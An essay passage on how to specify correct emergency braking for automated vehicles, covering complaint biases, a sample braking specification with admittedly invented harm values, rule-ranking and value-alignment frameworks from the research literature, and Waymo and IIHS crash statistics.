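None of these counts includes the total number of times the brakes were applied. A system used for a billion kilometres will draw more complaints than an equally good one used for a million. Trucks drive much farther in a year than most cars, so the gap between Tesla's 37 reports per 1,000 vehicles and Daimler's 1.4 would probably be even wider per kilometre.

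Drivers also differ in what they consider worth reporting. The cautious driver from the previous section might hardly notice a gentle slowdown beside a row of parked cars, while the late driver might report it as phantom braking. Drivers can only report what they notice. If a car brakes for a pedestrian in dark clothing whom the driver never sees, the driver will report that the road was empty. Nobody will report anything if the car fails to brake and the pedestrian steps back just in time.

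## What a specification of correct braking would have to contain

A designer can't learn from track tests and defect investigations how a car should brake on ordinary roads. That takes a fuller specification, which would have to answer at least nine questions:

1. What counts as a hazard, and how much does each kind matter? The designer needs a value for everything the car might hit. Leaving something out doesn't avoid the choice, because a car with no value for cats will drive as if hitting one were harmless.
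2. How much evidence does the car need before it brakes? The answer could be a probability, such as the threshold C/B, or a number of sensor frames. A probability adapts to the situation, while a number of frames is easier to test.
3. How hard should the car brake? The answer has to separate light from hard braking with a number. It also has to cover collisions that the car can't avoid, where Uber's system did not brake fully.
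4. How does traffic behind change the answer? Somebody has to decide whether harm to a tailgater counts in full, and what the car should assume when dirt blocks its rear sensors.
5. When should the car slow before a hazard appears? This requires a list of places and times, with a speed for each. "In a school zone" may be too narrow, since the girl in Santa Monica crossed just past the end of the slower zone.
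6. When should the car steer or sound the horn instead? Swerving can still work when it is too late to stop, but it may endanger someone in the next lane. The horn is nearly free of risk when a pedestrian is looking at his phone, though it helps only if he has time to react. It might also make a deer bolt into the car's path.
7. What should the car do about an object it can't identify? It needs a default assumption and a point at which it stops waiting for more evidence.
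8. What should the car do after contact? Pulling over clears the road but could drag somebody who is trapped underneath. After hitting an animal, the car may also have to identify it, since British law requires a report for a dog but not for a cat.
9. Who sets the values, and how can people revise them? Someone needs the authority to choose the numbers, and anyone who objects needs a way to get them changed.

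### A sample specification

This draft is for an automated driving system on city streets and country roads. Its numbers are made up and use the same units of harm as the earlier examples.

1. Harm to a person counts the same wherever that person is, and delay counts too. Hitting a pedestrian at speed counts as 1000 units. Killing a cat, a fox or any larger animal counts as 50, and killing a smaller one as 0.
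2. Brake when the expected harm averted is greater than the expected harm caused, including harm to people behind.
3. Use the gentlest braking that will avoid the collision. If none will, brake as hard as clause 2 allows.
4. Beside parked or queuing vehicles, drive at 30 km/h or less.
5. Unless the sensors have detected a hazard, stay within 10 km/h of the speed of surrounding traffic.
6. Steer around a hazard only where the road is clear. Sound the horn if someone may not have noticed the car.
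7. Brake lightly for an unidentified object. If the car still can't identify it at the last moment for stopping, treat it as a person.
8. After hitting anything, stop and stay there until a remote operator confirms that it is safe to move.
9. The regulator publishes these numbers, reviews them every year and replies to objections.

Clauses 1 and 2 determine whether the car should brake hard for the fox on the country lane. Suppose hitting the fox would also do 20 units of damage to the car, so that stopping averts 70 units of harm. Hard braking causes 10 units of harm on an empty road and 200 with a van close behind, so the car should stop in the first case but not in the second. Light braking with the van behind causes 5 units, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the fox's chance of escape by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points. The draft doesn't specify how to estimate that chance.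 It also doesn't specify whether the car should have been driving at 80 km/h past a hedge, because clause 4 covers only vehicles.

If the car hits the fox, clause 8 requires it to remain stopped in its lane on a fast road. That conflicts with clause 2, because stopping there would probably cause more harm than it prevents.

When a child steps out from between parked cars, clauses 2 and 3 require full braking, and hardly anyone would object. People would object to clause 4, because whether the Waymo in Santa Monica passed the school correctly depends on which of two plausible speed limits the clause sets. The Waymo was doing 17 mph (27 km/h), so it would have complied with the clause as written. If the limit were 25 km/h, it would have been going too fast, and by the earlier calculation a car that kept to that limit would have stopped just short of the girl.

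Clause 2 covers the man at the kerb with his phone, provided the software can estimate how likely he is to step out. On an empty road, light braking is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.25%, so the car should slow down at 1% but not at 0.01%. The draft works less well for the driver who slows beside parked cars before anyone has appeared. If other traffic is doing 50 km/h, clause 4 limits the car to 30 km/h, while clause 5 requires at least 40.

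One fix is to apply clause 4 only where the chance of someone stepping out in the next 200 metres is above one in 500,000, and to let it override clause 5 there. The car could then keep up with traffic on quiet streets and still slow down outside schools.

But this makes clause 4 much harder to check. Anyone with a speed camera can tell whether a car is doing 30 km/h beside parked cars. To check the new version, an inspector would also need the company's estimate of the risk, and a car that underestimated the risk everywhere would appear to comply.

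The repair also clashes with clause 1. The threshold of one in 500,000 assumed that only one car was delayed. If ten cars behind it are delayed too, the threshold rises to about one in 45,000. On a street where the chance is one in 100,000, the car should therefore slow down if it is alone but not if ten cars are following it. Parents might reasonably object that a queue of cars doesn't make the street any safer for their children.

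### Ranking the rules

Clauses 4 and 5 conflicted because the draft didn't rank them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a formal method, used at the self-driving company nuTonomy, for ranking requirements. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation.

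A rule against hitting people could score 1 for any collision and 0 otherwise, but then slowing down wouldn't improve the score once a collision was unavoidable. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking improves the score even when the car can't stop in time.

A rulebook may leave some rules unranked against each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Suppose a fox is in the lane and the van is far enough back that a collision would dent both vehicles but hurt nobody. The designer ranks both the fox's life and vehicle damage above delay, but doesn't rank them against each other:

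| Response | Chance of killing the fox | Expected vehicle damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0% | €500 | 8 s |
| Brake gently | 80% | €50 | 3 s |
| Keep the same speed | 90% | €50 | 0 s |

Braking gently is better than keeping the same speed, because it is worse only on delay and better on the fox's life, which ranks higher. Neither hard nor gentle braking ranks above the other, because hard braking is better for the fox and gentle braking is better for the vehicles. The car should brake hard if someone ranks the fox above damage, and gently if they rank damage higher. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful, because a regulator can fix the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers.

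Strict ranking has the same problem as the German ethics commission's ranking of people over animals, because the slightest extra risk to a passenger outweighs any number of dogs. A designer can get around this in two ways within a rulebook:

- **A tolerance.** The rule about injury could score zero until the risk exceeds, say, one in 100,000. But if a fleet brakes for a million dogs at just under that risk, nearly ten people could get hurt without any single stop violating the rule.
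- **Equal rank.** The designer could give both rules the same rank and add their scores together with weights. This brings back the question of how much a dog counts compared with a person.

Censi and colleagues also show how a ranking can make a crash worse. In one experiment, their planning software controlled a car doing 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. Braking was limited to 3.5 m/s², so a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the software steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When collisions that would be the car's own fault were ranked as worse, the software kept the car in its lane, where it would crash at a higher speed but the other driver would be to blame. At 8 m/s², the car could have stopped in less than 6 metres once the brakes took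 hold, so the choice arose only because of the limit on braking.

NuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They put human safety at the top and consider every other priority open to discussion. They also think the priorities that concern safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

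### Changing the rules with the situation

A single ranking may not suit every road. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) extends the operational design domain, the term engineers already use for the set of conditions in which a system can drive safely. The paper's Value-Aligned Operational Design Domain (VODD) adds a ranking of goals that the car may trade against each other on its own. It also sets conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain, each with a required level of confidence. The exit conditions specify who or what takes over.

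In Rakow and colleagues' example, a car on a motorway may choose freely between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic. But if it becomes 85% confident that the journey will take over 20% longer than planned, it must ask the driver.

A company could write a similar domain for braking on residential streets. It might let the car trade passengers' comfort against delay, as long as this didn't raise the risk to pedestrians. Once the car estimated a 30% chance that it was near a school at drop-off time, it would switch to a stricter domain with a speed limit of 20 km/h. If it had stopped for ducks that wouldn't move, it would request instructions from a remote operator.

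Asking an operator suits decisions that can wait, but the fox leaves too little time. A car doing 80 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop, so if the fox appears at 60 metres, an operator has 0.8 seconds to understand the scene and reply. Rakow and colleagues anticipate this problem with a design that estimates the last moment at which an answer would still help, and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes. In nearly all emergency braking, the car would end up using the fallback, so somebody would have to choose it in advance.

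People also have to choose the goals, their ranking and the confidence levels. The 30% threshold in the school example is low because switching unnecessarily delays the car by a few seconds, while failing to switch could lead to a child being injured. If the company required 90% confidence, a car that estimated an 80% chance that it was outside a school would keep driving at the higher speed.

To find out what people value, Rakow and colleagues would start with rough assumptions, simulate encounters in which goals conflict, show these to the people affected and revise the assumptions. They also want cars to log enough detail to explain later complaints. For instance, if a cyclist feels intimidated because a passing car splashed water, a record of distance and speed won't show the cause. A complaint about needless braking would similarly require a record of what the car detected ahead and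 behind. Rakow and colleagues leave open how often a car may sacrifice a value and still count as upholding it. If a car spares the dog on 60% of the occasions when it safely could, it is unclear whether the car upholds the value of protecting dogs.

### Terms that more data can't sharpen

Many of the choices so far involve vague terms, such as "small animal", "harsh braking" and "close behind". Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't resolve this kind of vagueness. They start from an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain doesn't seem to turn a heap into something else, yet if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. They distinguish three views of where the boundary lies, and these apply to harsh braking too:

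- **There is an exact boundary that nobody knows.** Braking might become harsh at exactly 3.1 m/s², and enough data about passengers and drivers could help to find that figure.
- **Nothing in the world fixes a boundary.** Even someone who knew every fact about braking would have no objective reason to choose 3.1 over 3.2.
- **The boundary depends on how a community uses the word.** Drivers in two cities could draw it in different places without either group being mistaken.

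If the first view is right, a company should keep collecting data, but on the other two, data alone won't be enough. Dobbe and colleagues make a related distinction between uncertainty, where the system has yet to learn something about its environment, and indeterminacy, where no agreed standard exists. The chance that the man at the kerb will step out is uncertain, and recordings of pedestrians can narrow it down. Whether a 1% risk is acceptable may be indeterminate.

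They also borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they matter to a similar degree but in such different ways that neither is better, nor are they exactly equal. Someone might feel this about sparing a fox and sparing 20 commuters a short delay. If the two were exactly equal, shortening the delay by one second would make sparing the fox the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

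A regulator could still write a specification by picking a threshold, such as defining harsh braking as anything above 3 m/s². Speed limits already work this way. No fact makes 50 km/h the correct limit for a town instead of 49, yet drivers and police manage well with the number somebody picked. Because "harsh" is vague, however, the data alone can't justify the threshold. One possible further justification is that the people affected had a say in choosing it.

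Dobbe and colleagues propose roughly this. They want developers to give those people a way to object at every stage, from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it on the road, and to keep open the option of not building it. They ask whether people can leave the system ("exit") or change it ("voice"). A passenger who dislikes a robotaxi's braking can use another company, but a pedestrian or a motorcyclist can't choose which cars they meet, so voice matters more for them. Dobbe and colleagues count animals among those affected. Since a fox can't object, somebody would have to speak for it, and the result might depend on whether that person was an animal-welfare campaigner or a haulier.

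Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, argues that the problem is how to deliberate about roads as automated cars change them, and that formalising safety beforehand is a mistake. He points out that the concept of jaywalking emerged only after cars had changed what roads were for. Automated cars could similarly change what counts as correct braking. If people learn that these cars always stop, more people may step out in front of them, and a threshold based on today's pedestrians would then be wrong.

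That is a good reason to revise the numbers regularly, but a car still needs some number before it can drive. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) offer criteria that could apply to a provisional choice. They argue that robots that keep learning after deployment will never match human values completely, partly because values change and whoever selects them may not represent everyone. The remaining risk is acceptable, in their view, if it is limited and justified, and if people can still modify the assessment of it. They compare this to a playground, where children will fall but the builder can keep the heights low and the ground soft.

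The 30 km/h limit in clause 4 works a little like soft ground, since it makes most collisions with children less severe but doesn't prevent them all. It could meet all three criteria if the regulator published its reasoning and reviewed the limit. A company's secret threshold would fail at least the second criterion, because nobody outside the company could examine the justification.

### Whether lower totals are enough

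Someone might object that if automated cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, it hardly matters whether each stop was correct, and years spent drafting a specification would only delay a technology that prevents injuries. Jonathan Adkins, who leads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

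The crash figures strengthen this objection. The latest independent comparison is Teoh and colleagues' study covering 2021 to 2024, which also supplied the rear-end figures. After removing duplicates, incidents on private land and incidents in which the automation was off, they had 736 crashes, and judged 22% of them worth reporting to the police. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage. They compared Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places.

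According to IIHS, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. IIHS also notes that people fail to report around half of all crashes. The human figures include only reported crashes, so the study may understate Waymo's advantage.

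Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares the cars with police data for surface streets in the same cities, adjusted for where Waymos drive and, for injury crashes, for underreporting. It found that Waymos had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the company's research has been peer reviewed, but also that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

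If Waymo's figures are right, its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. Delaying 100 million miles of driving until everyone agreed on a specification would mean about 310 more injury crashes, if average human drivers covered those miles instead. This is a strong argument against making agreement a condition for letting the cars drive. It is a much weaker argument against writing a specification at all, because the software needs some braking rule anyway.

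A total can also fall while one group's risk rises. Here Waymo has a partial answer, because it breaks its injury crashes down by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

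Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists seem much better off, so there is no sign in these numbers that Waymo has protected its passengers at their expense. But front-to-rear crashes fell by much less than other types, and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. Waymo's cars rarely run into anyone from behind, so in most of the 88 front-to-rear crashes, someone else probably hit the Waymo. The table doesn't show whether needless braking contributed to any of these crashes, or whether the cars were waiting at red lights.

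The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data on human drivers has no equivalent. For example, it omits a crash in which a Waymo brakes for a shadow, the van behind it stops in time, and a third car hits the van. Empty cars also complicate the figures, since Jang finds that 52% of driverless cars' crashes happened with no passenger inside. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty automated car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Fewer injuries are still good, but that part of the gap isn't evidence of better braking.

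These totals exclude animals because Waymo's injury categories count only road users. Two fleets could therefore have identical figures even if one stopped for every cat and the other stopped for none. That won't matter to someone who gives animals no weight, but low injury totals can't justify that value judgment.

Totals also do little to help an engineer decide what to change. The 88 front-to-rear crashes might be a reason to brake earlier, brake more gently, raise the threshold for hard braking or change nothing. Trying each option and watching the total would take far too long. Suppose a new threshold would cut injury crashes by 10%, from 0.67 to 0.60 per million miles. Each version of the software would have to drive about 2.2 billion miles to give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is eight times the distance Waymo's driverless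 cars had covered by June 2026. The engineer could learn much sooner from a log of every hard stop that recorded what was ahead, what was behind and how the software had estimated the risk. But the engineer would then need a standard for deciding which of those stops were mistakes.
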